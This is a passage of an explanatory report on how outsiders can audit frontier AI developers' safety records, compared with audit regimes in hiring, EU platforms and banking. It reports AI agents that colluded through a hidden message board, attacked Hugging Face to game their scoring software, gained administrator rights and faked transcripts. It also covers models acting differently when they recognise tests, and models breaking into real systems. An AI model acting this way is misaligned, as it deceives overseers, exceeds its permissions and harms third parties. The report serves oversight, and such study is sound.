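- **Slower chips than she assumed.** The gap would disappear completely if the chips had run at 23% of their peak. In tests by Donaghy and colleagues, well-optimised ordinary software achieved 40.5% on one machine with eight chips, but only 26.6% on six machines with a slow network between them. Their own reproducible software managed around 5%. An auditor who assumed 40% for their project would have found about seven-eighths of its computing power missing.
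- **Repeated calculations.** Chips often recalculate intermediate results because they don't have enough memory to keep them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25.
- **Breakdowns.** Donaghy and colleagues had their cluster for 29.5 days but spent only 27.8 of them training.
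- **Other work.** The company may have used the cluster for trial runs, tests of checkpoints, generating training data or serving customers.

The auditor should check the company's explanation herself. She can ask for a list of every job on the cluster that month, with each job's owner and chip-hours. She can watch the company repeat a few hundred steps of the declared run and measure the speed herself. This is probably her best single check, because it replaces her guess of 40% with a measurement. She can also compare the company's figures with electricity readings or cloud provider bills, which the company didn't write.

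Suppose that her measurements confirm the 40%, counting every operation the chips performed, and that the other answers lead to this account:

| Use of the cluster | Operations | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 6.0 × 10^24 | 58% | Size of the model and the data |
| Repeated calculations | 1.5 × 10^24 | 14% | Training code and the supervised repeat |
| Trial runs | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | Job list and matching log entries |
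| Time lost to breakdowns | 0.6 × 10^24 | 6% | Job list and error reports |
| Unexplained | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10% | None |

The last 10% may just be errors in the estimates, but it is also about as much computing power as Ai2 needed to pre-train its largest Olmo 3 model. She should report the gap, and next year she could ask for better measurements from the start.

The calculation covers only the chips the auditor knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which deals with governments that may be determined to cheat, treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones. An auditor of one company has an easier job, because payments for rented chips should appear in the company's financial accounts. Baker and colleagues also propose independent power sensors and devices that intercept the traffic between chips,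 but they expect that developers can get around such devices until there is much more research.

Accounting for computing power also can't reveal small omissions. If the unlogged fine-tuning of Heron involved 4 million tokens and a model of 100 billion parameters, it needed about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, which this cluster can perform in less than a second. The pathogen tests would have taken even less time. She might still find both jobs in the list of jobs, which has a line for every job, however small, but only if the company hasn't edited the list.

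### What people know but never wrote down

Some omissions leave no trace in any computer, so the auditor has to talk to people. An engineer may have thought the pathogen questions were perfectly good but kept quiet because the launch was close. A manager may have decided not to run a test because she expected a bad result.

Interviews work best when an auditor sees people separately and asks specific questions. She could ask each member of the testing team to list the tests they remember from March, then compare their answers with the log. If three people remember a second test that isn't in the log, she has evidence that the log is incomplete, which checking more hashes would be unlikely to give her. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that interviews and whistleblowers can also help to check loosely worded promises, such as taking safety seriously,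 whereas technical methods are often limited to narrow claims.

Whistleblowers can help even when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, and both could start with little preparation. How well they work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of numbers. If each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting the violation, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64% when 20 people know, but only 14% when three do. Colleagues influence each other, so the true figures could be much higher or lower. Where AI agents run most of the tests, very few people may know about a bad result.

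Penalties give people a reason to speak up, but an omission is hard to punish if nobody has claimed that the record is complete. The auditor can therefore ask the head of testing to sign a list of all the tests for dangerous biological abilities that the company ran on the model. If a test is missing, the head of testing has made a false statement, which the Illinois act already penalises when it is material and concerns catastrophic risk. The list should include every test that anybody started, even those the team abandoned, repeated or, as in the pathogen example, threw out because of bad questions.

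## What auditors can do with the records

The fourth premise is that auditors can get hold of the records and understand them, since even a complete and accurate log is useless to them otherwise. Until recently there was little evidence to test this, because hardly anyone outside a leading AI company had seen its internal safety records. Since 2025, developers have shown some of these records to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR has published accounts of what it saw, what it had to leave out and where it disagreed with the developer.

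### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much she had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express this, and want every audit report to state its level. Depending on the level, the auditor may have access to the model's parameters, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The last column of the table applies the levels to Heron, the invented model whose system card gave the refusal rate of a different version.

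| Level | How the auditor works | What she might conclude about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company tells her | The service refuses 91% of harmful requests, not 96.8% |
| 2 | Sees more non-public material and examines the company as a whole | Untested versions can reach customers because nobody compares fingerprints before a release |
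| 3 | Takes less for granted and covers all the relevant systems, processes and risks | No other release had the same fault |
| 4 | Checks continuously and can rule out significant deception | Nobody at the company swapped the files on purpose |

Level 1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor would need evidence that a determined company couldn't fake, and the tools for that are still too slow, too easy to tamper with, or limited to small models.

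A high level doesn't mean the company is safe. An auditor can reach a damning conclusion at level 2, and a company could advertise the level while saying little about the conclusion.

It is hard to say how long an audit at each level would take. Brundage and colleagues envisage anything from an audit with an end date to permanent checking. METR's list of projects gives one indication, though only for one kind of safeguard at one company. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

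### Auditors on the payroll

Banks and listed companies have long had internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. Gomez and colleagues consider how AI developers could do the same. The main advantage is that an internal auditor could ask about the pathogen tests in March, while the files still exist and the engineers remember why they rejected the questions.

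Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things an auditor can examine. Findings about the model, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, are the most direct evidence of danger. They also require scarce specialists and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, stay valid longer, and experienced IT auditors already have most of the skills needed. Findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, stay valid longest and cost least. But even a perfect governance audit can't establish whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen, so a company needs all three kinds of findings.

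One proposal is for a permanent chief audit executive to bring in outside specialists. The executive can see the most sensitive material, while each specialist gets only what the task requires. The company can also have specialists work in a sealed "clean room", or give them temporary access with a limit on how much they can retrieve.

The weakness of internal auditing is independence, which Gomez and colleagues note is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If the board wants the launch as much as the managers do, a critical report may change nothing, and the public may never hear of it. Internal auditors can find problems early and keep the evidence, but someone outside the company still has to check what the board did about their reports.

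In late 2025, few developers seemed to have anything this broad. Gomez and colleagues found that companies hired outsiders to test particular abilities and safeguards, and obtained general security certificates. They found little evidence that outsiders checked governance or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Outside checks also mostly missed the risks of models that staff were using before release.

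### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. For the first report, a pilot in 2025, METR received drafts with and without redactions, then asked for more evidence and got it in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). This exchange led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. Anthropic said that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices.

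The next report, in February 2026, was about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work or oversight. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted text, a draft of its internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also assessed the redactions, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good and whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's.

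METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the tests were. The model may have behaved better because it recognised some of them as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before release doesn't have that evidence.

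Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the revision too. METR recommends that readers start with the first review, which covers Anthropic's original version. The review improved the report but came too late to affect the release.

METR did two reviews for Anthropic's August 2026 report, on very different terms. For one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions.

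In October, Anthropic announced much deeper access for independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like" and says it is meant to close the gap between what the evaluators understand and what the company does. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analyses.

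Giving auditors more access didn't let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

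In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. An early warning threshold has the same purpose as the 38% alarm in the biology example, so it matters a good deal whether a company notices that its model has reached it. METR could dispute Anthropic's reading because it had seen extensive internal data. Readers of the review can't easily decide who is right, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together.

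In these reviews, METR assessed whether Anthropic's argument was convincing. It had no agreed standard to judge against, so the reviews were not audits in the strict sense. But they show that outsiders can understand a developer's safety records well enough to find gaps in the reasoning, at least when the developer answers their questions.

Preparing records for an outsider can also be useful in itself. In July 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and they found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 180 days, like the company in the Illinois example,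 that transcript would have been gone by then. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### 1,300 transcripts of an attack

The most detailed public account of outsiders working with a developer's raw records concerns the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tasks found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains what they could and couldn't learn from the records.

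The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and private reasoning of one agent, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they reconstructed the order of events, who had assigned work to whom and why agents had joined in. Many agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the software that scored them. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers, a motive nobody could have inferred from the damage at Hugging Face.

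The investigators also checked whether the records were complete. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. They then picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, much as a financial auditor traces a delivery note to the accounts. They concluded that their transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

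Some of the gaps could not be filled:

- **Lost records.** Agents had been using an earlier message board in June. OpenAI wiped it on 6 July when it replaced the software the board ran on, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then.
- **False records.** Agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. More than 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All those the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a subtler one might have escaped them.
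- **Possible tampering.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by the 19th agents had administrator rights on the machines that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but couldn't rule it out.
- **The model.** An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so the investigators couldn't run it to see whether it would do the same again.
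- **The cause.** OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions beforehand. How training had produced this behaviour wasn't one of them, and neither was whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The false records are a new kind of problem for auditors. A log that software writes automatically is usually better evidence than a form that an engineer fills in, because the software has no stake in the result. But these agents had a stake and could interfere with the record. In October, METR argued that developers should protect their tools for observing AI systems as carefully as anything else critical to security.

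There was also too much material for the investigators to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, one person reading full-time would need about a century to read them all. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took some time to discover, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reading agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators spot-checked the work but couldn't rule out that the reading agents had misled them.

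The investigation therefore only partly supports the fourth premise. In six days, three capable people with good access and a great deal of computing power learned what a very large set of records showed about one week. They had to rely on AI for much of the reading, and they could say little about why the events had happened.

### Whether documents can replace the model

Some of what the investigators wanted to know wasn't in any document. People have long disagreed about how much an auditor can learn without direct access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) is the first full statement of the case for deeper access.

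An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With "white-box" access, she can also inspect its parameters and internal activity, which lets her search systematically for inputs that break its safeguards. She can also fine-tune a copy to find out whether training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues also ask for documents, code, data and internal test results, because these help an auditor decide what to look for. They object to audits that rely on queries alone, but much of their argument also applies to audits that rely on paperwork alone.

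Documents take fewer resources to examine than the model itself, and the company can share them without exposing the model's parameters to theft. They are also the only way to learn who approved a release or which tests the team threw out. METR reached useful conclusions about Opus 4.6 mostly by reading and asking questions, but it couldn't settle its main disagreement with Anthropic that way. Finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test requires experiments on the model, so METR recommended deeper investigation of the question.

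| Question | With records only | With the released model only |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team discard a bad test? | Yes, if somebody recorded it | No |
| How often does the released version refuse? | Only if the tested version has the same fingerprint | Yes |
| Were the discarded pathogen questions really faulty? | Partly, from the questions and answers | No; she also needs the questions and the March checkpoints |
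| Does the model recognise tests? | Sometimes, from its written reasoning | Partly; white-box access helps |
| Which training data caused a behaviour? | She can identify suspects | No; somebody has to retrain a model without them |

The third and fifth questions need both, and they often matter most after something has gone wrong. METR's own requests have moved in the same direction. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of AI misbehaviour to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. In another proposal, from October 2026, on unreleased models, METR asks for internal transcripts and checkpoints. Developers can meet these requests only if they have kept the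 material.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has a different objection to audits based on documents. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outsiders to spend less effort checking claims and more producing evidence, as scientists would, and to publish as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evidence themselves and notice if an evaluator was incompetent or too friendly.

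Her argument is strong against audits of system cards and summaries, but it doesn't make the underlying records less valuable. Her own investigation depended on transcripts that OpenAI had happened to keep. Her argument does mean that auditors should be free to choose their own questions, because auditors who can check only the company's claims will probably miss whatever the company didn't think to examine.

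### Trade secrets and stolen models

Companies' first objection to deep access is that information could leak. Anthropic points out that some safety information would help malicious people and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. An auditor who works for several developers would be an attractive target because she would hold secrets belonging to all of them.

This worry has a basis in real incidents. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security. METR (2026) says its safeguards already included yearly security tests and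 software that escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. For the most sensitive material, they suggest letting only part of the audit team see it, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could examine the material and report only the answer. The Hugging Face investigation suggests some caution about using AI this way, since an auditor who can't see the original material can't spot-check the answer.

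Working on the premises is the better solution, but it makes the auditor depend on the company's computers and on the files that its staff choose to give her. She can reduce this dependence by choosing and cross-checking the sample herself.

METR could see the evidence redacted from the published report in November, but nobody else can use it to check METR's judgment, so the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is a limited improvement, and it depends on the terms of each agreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents inside several companies, any of which could have withdrawn partway through. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that participants removed a number of other interesting details without any note in the report.

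### Too few auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have until 31 December to hire an external auditor. They will have few auditors to choose from. The OpenAI investigation used three people, and Anthropic's embedded team has six. METR has raised commitments of around $71 million, so money isn't its only constraint. A statement reproduced in *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development". According to the statement, they struggle to build tests fast enough, or even to read and answer all of developers' safety claims.

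One remedy is to divide the work. Most of the steps in tracing Heron's refusal rate required no knowledge of machine learning. Someone trained in ordinary IT auditing could have compared the fingerprints, counted the refusals and checked the dates. They could also find out whether the board saw the test results. Gomez and colleagues similarly judge that only audits of the model itself depend heavily on scarce specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia where one organisation does not have all the skills needed. They also recommend an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for different specialities.

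Besides METR, Anthropic already works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. It is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture can supply far more people than METR, but it is harder to tell from outside whether they will know when a result looks wrong. METR's staff run such tests themselves, so they noticed that Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested. Someone working from a checklist would probably have recorded only that Anthropic had done an alignment assessment.

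AI could do more of the reading, and it will have to. As models improve, they should make fewer of the mistakes the investigators described. But auditors would be wise not to rely only on a model from the company being audited, and they will still need someone who can tell a good summary from a misleading one.

### Audits that go out of date

On 5 November, METR published its review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. By then, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a developer would release three between yearly audits, not counting smaller updates.

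Faster reviews would help a little, but a thorough review takes time. Separating audits from releases is more promising. METR (2026) concluded from its work on the Frontier Risk Report that, for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising than assessing one model when it is released. By the time of a release, the greater danger may come from an unreleased model that staff are already using.

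An auditor who visits regularly can also concentrate on things that change slowly. Suppose she confirms in January that Heron's developer can't release a version unless its fingerprint matches a test report. That finding will still be useful in June, after four new versions, as long as nobody has changed the rule or the software that enforces it. But her measurement of the January version's refusal rate will be of little use by then. Brundage and colleagues would combine regular deep assessments of this kind with extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of what changes daily.

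Embedded evaluators like METR's team at Anthropic can learn more, because they can follow decisions as people make them. They could see a bad test result before anyone had explained it away. But they also see the same colleagues every day and come to depend on their help, which can make it harder to stay independent. Financial auditors face a similar problem with long-standing clients, especially when the client pays them.

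### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit pays for the audit. The Illinois act also has the company hire its own auditor, although the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company, and a company that dislikes one auditor can look for another. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial relationships, for standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They think alternatives to payment by the company deserve urgent attention. One possibility would be a fund that all large developers pay into, with a public body choosing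 the auditor.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the free use is still a form of dependence. In the Hugging Face investigation alone, METR used about $400,000 worth of model credits from OpenAI, and it couldn't have analysed the transcripts without them. Unlike a fee, the credits had no obvious use except to examine the company that provided them.

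An auditor's dependence on a company for access probably matters more than dependence on it for money. METR acknowledges in its account of the investigation that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to the records wouldn't have to weigh such concerns, even if the company were paying her.

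One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That would exclude investors, but evaluators could still have other commercial interests. Accenture, for example, helps companies adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the firms that make it.

The same caution applies to advice about what the rules should be. PwC, which told NTIA how much documentation auditors need, sells audits, and Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the White House accord, has a similar interest. Staff of METR and of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, are among the many contributors to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and both organisations could gain work from it. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and they know more than most people about what an audit requires. But they are all likely to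 overestimate how much auditing is worth buying, so a lawmaker should look for evidence from audits that are already compulsory.

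## What compulsory audits in hiring, online platforms and banking have shown

The fifth premise is that audit findings change what developers do. Nobody can test this directly yet, because the compulsory audits in Illinois don't start until 2028. But New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union have completed two rounds of yearly audits and part of a third. American banks have had official guidance on checking their models since 2011.

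### Hiring software in New York

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

The auditor's main task is a short calculation. Suppose the software passes 90 of 300 men and 42 of 200 women on to an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the "impact ratio" for women is

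$$\frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.70$$

A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and can keep using the software. In theory, applicants will avoid employers with bad figures, and employers will then want fairer software.

That can only work if employers publish. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only software that replaces or outweighs human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit. "Null compliance" is the paper's term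 for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a good reason not to publish them. A single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.70 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

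Even when an employer cooperates, its auditor may lack data. Most employers rent their software from a vendor, and the city's rules apply only to the employer. *Null Compliance* notes that usually neither the employer nor the auditor has direct access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings. The auditor can calculate a ratio from applicants' results but can't trace a low ratio to its cause. Frontier developers would have less excuse for missing data, because they train their own models and hold most of the records.

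The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It was also missing many complaints, since 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.

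Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 problems concerned the auditors' independence, data or methods. Their firm offers such audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review published audits more carefully and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

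The review therefore changed the department's procedures, but there is no sign yet that it changed any employer's software. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing or increasing discrimination in hiring.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's rules are much stronger on paper. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to all relevant data and publish the report. If the auditor's opinion on an obligation isn't positive, the report must recommend specific measures, and the platform then publishes what it did about them. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

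KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Obligations with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Evidently a few failures are enough for a negative overall opinion. The percentages for obligations exclude cases where auditors reached no conclusion but still add up to 100, which makes the results look more complete than they were. KPMG also audits some of these platforms.

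Yearly audits of about 20 very large companies are clearly feasible. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19, partly by limiting what they examined. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out, for example, that EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Those systems determine what people watch, so the report leaves out much of YouTube.

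The auditors mostly relied on methods from financial and IT auditing, such as inspecting documents and confirming that a control works on the day they look. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Checkbox* that these methods suit financial accounts better than an algorithm that responds to its users. They cite research on TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. In one test, 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who compared such explanations only with TikTok's own documents might never notice that they were false. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows those users.

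### Why auditors reached no conclusion

Auditors most often gave no conclusion because the Commission was already investigating. EY gave none on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duties to assess systemic risks and protect children, because the Commission might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. An industry group of audit firms had recommended this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip these duties, which are often where a second opinion would be most useful. In the 2025 reports, 18% of services still got no conclusion on whether they had properly assessed their risks.

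Vague criteria caused a different problem. EY audited Facebook against the text of the law and, where available, the company's own definitions. Facebook, for example, defines "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Campaign groups had objected that when users chose a feed not based on profiling, Facebook and Instagram didn't keep that choice. Holznagel notes that EY didn't raise this, probably because EY hadn't worked out what the rule required. The definitions are at least public now, so other people can dispute them.

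Missing records also limited what auditors could conclude. KPMG reports that auditors of Zalando, an online fashion shop, often had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The DSA requires platforms to preserve the documents behind their risk assessments, and most passed this requirement easily. X was the exception. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, couldn't verify that X had kept the necessary documents, or even that it had created them. X also told FTI that it had assessed certain data risks separately, but it never gave FTI that assessment.

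### What platforms did about bad findings

FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the systemic-risk duties, and it did so even though the Commission was investigating X. It found that X hadn't properly examined how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations, arguing that the rules were still unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

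X then hired another firm, BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. In 2025, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. A small part of the improvement in KPMG's figures may therefore come from one company's change of auditor. Under the EU's detailed audit rules, platforms should never interfere with an audit or its conclusions, but the DSA doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor.

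Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor but ignored its main finding, which concerned protecting children. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), FTI has now found Pornhub non-compliant on this two years running. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive users to less safe sites. FTI rejects that reasoning.

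Other findings seem to have had more effect. Negative opinions on platforms' public libraries of advertisements fell from roughly 63% to 19%, and those on manipulative design fell from about 26% to 5%. Platforms can fix such things without giving up much. But negative opinions on whether platforms promptly told people the outcome of their reports of illegal content, and how to appeal, rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG also found limited evidence that fixes to how platforms handle these reports would last. Negative opinions on recommendation systems disappeared altogether, but the auditors' limited testing of the algorithms makes this weaker evidence of improvement.

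Reviews of the platforms' risk assessments found less progress than reviews of the audit opinions. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, a comparison by two civil-society groups, found "no meaningful evolution" between the first two sets of published reports in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) judged the assessments unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form. The civil-society groups campaign for stricter rules and KPMG sells audits, so neither side is neutral. They also measured different things, and a platform can improve its procedures every year while still writing an evasive account of its effect on elections.

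The Commission has had more influence than the auditors. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and has since fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In the first round of audits, AliExpress's auditor had given no conclusion on its systemic-risk duties. TikTok got a gentler result by making binding commitments on advertising transparency, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes. But the Commission works slowly. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, but concluded only three.

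Nobody has shown how much the audits contributed to these cases. The Commission and national regulators spent a year going through the first reports, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). But the Commission makes its own legal findings, and its investigation of X began in 2023, before any audit report existed.

### Fifteen years of rules for banks' models

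Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, detect money laundering and estimate possible losses. In April 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of relying on these models. Under the guidance, banks were to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it might fail. People who hadn't built the model were to validate it, and they needed enough authority in the bank to get it changed.

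Validators check both the reasoning behind a model and its results. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default within a year, and 5% do. The validator looks for the reason, such as an assumption about unemployment that no longer holds. If the developer has left and never wrote the assumption down, the validator may have to reconstruct the model before criticising it.

Of the three regimes, banking is the closest to the proposals for AI, because it combines records made during development with independent checks. It also has the least public evidence of results. Supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so outsiders can't count how many banks had inadequate documentation or how often a validator got a model withdrawn.

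In April 2026 the regulators replaced the guidance. The letter accompanying the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling over 15 years. It includes no figures on how well the old guidance worked. The new version still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, but the regulators expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

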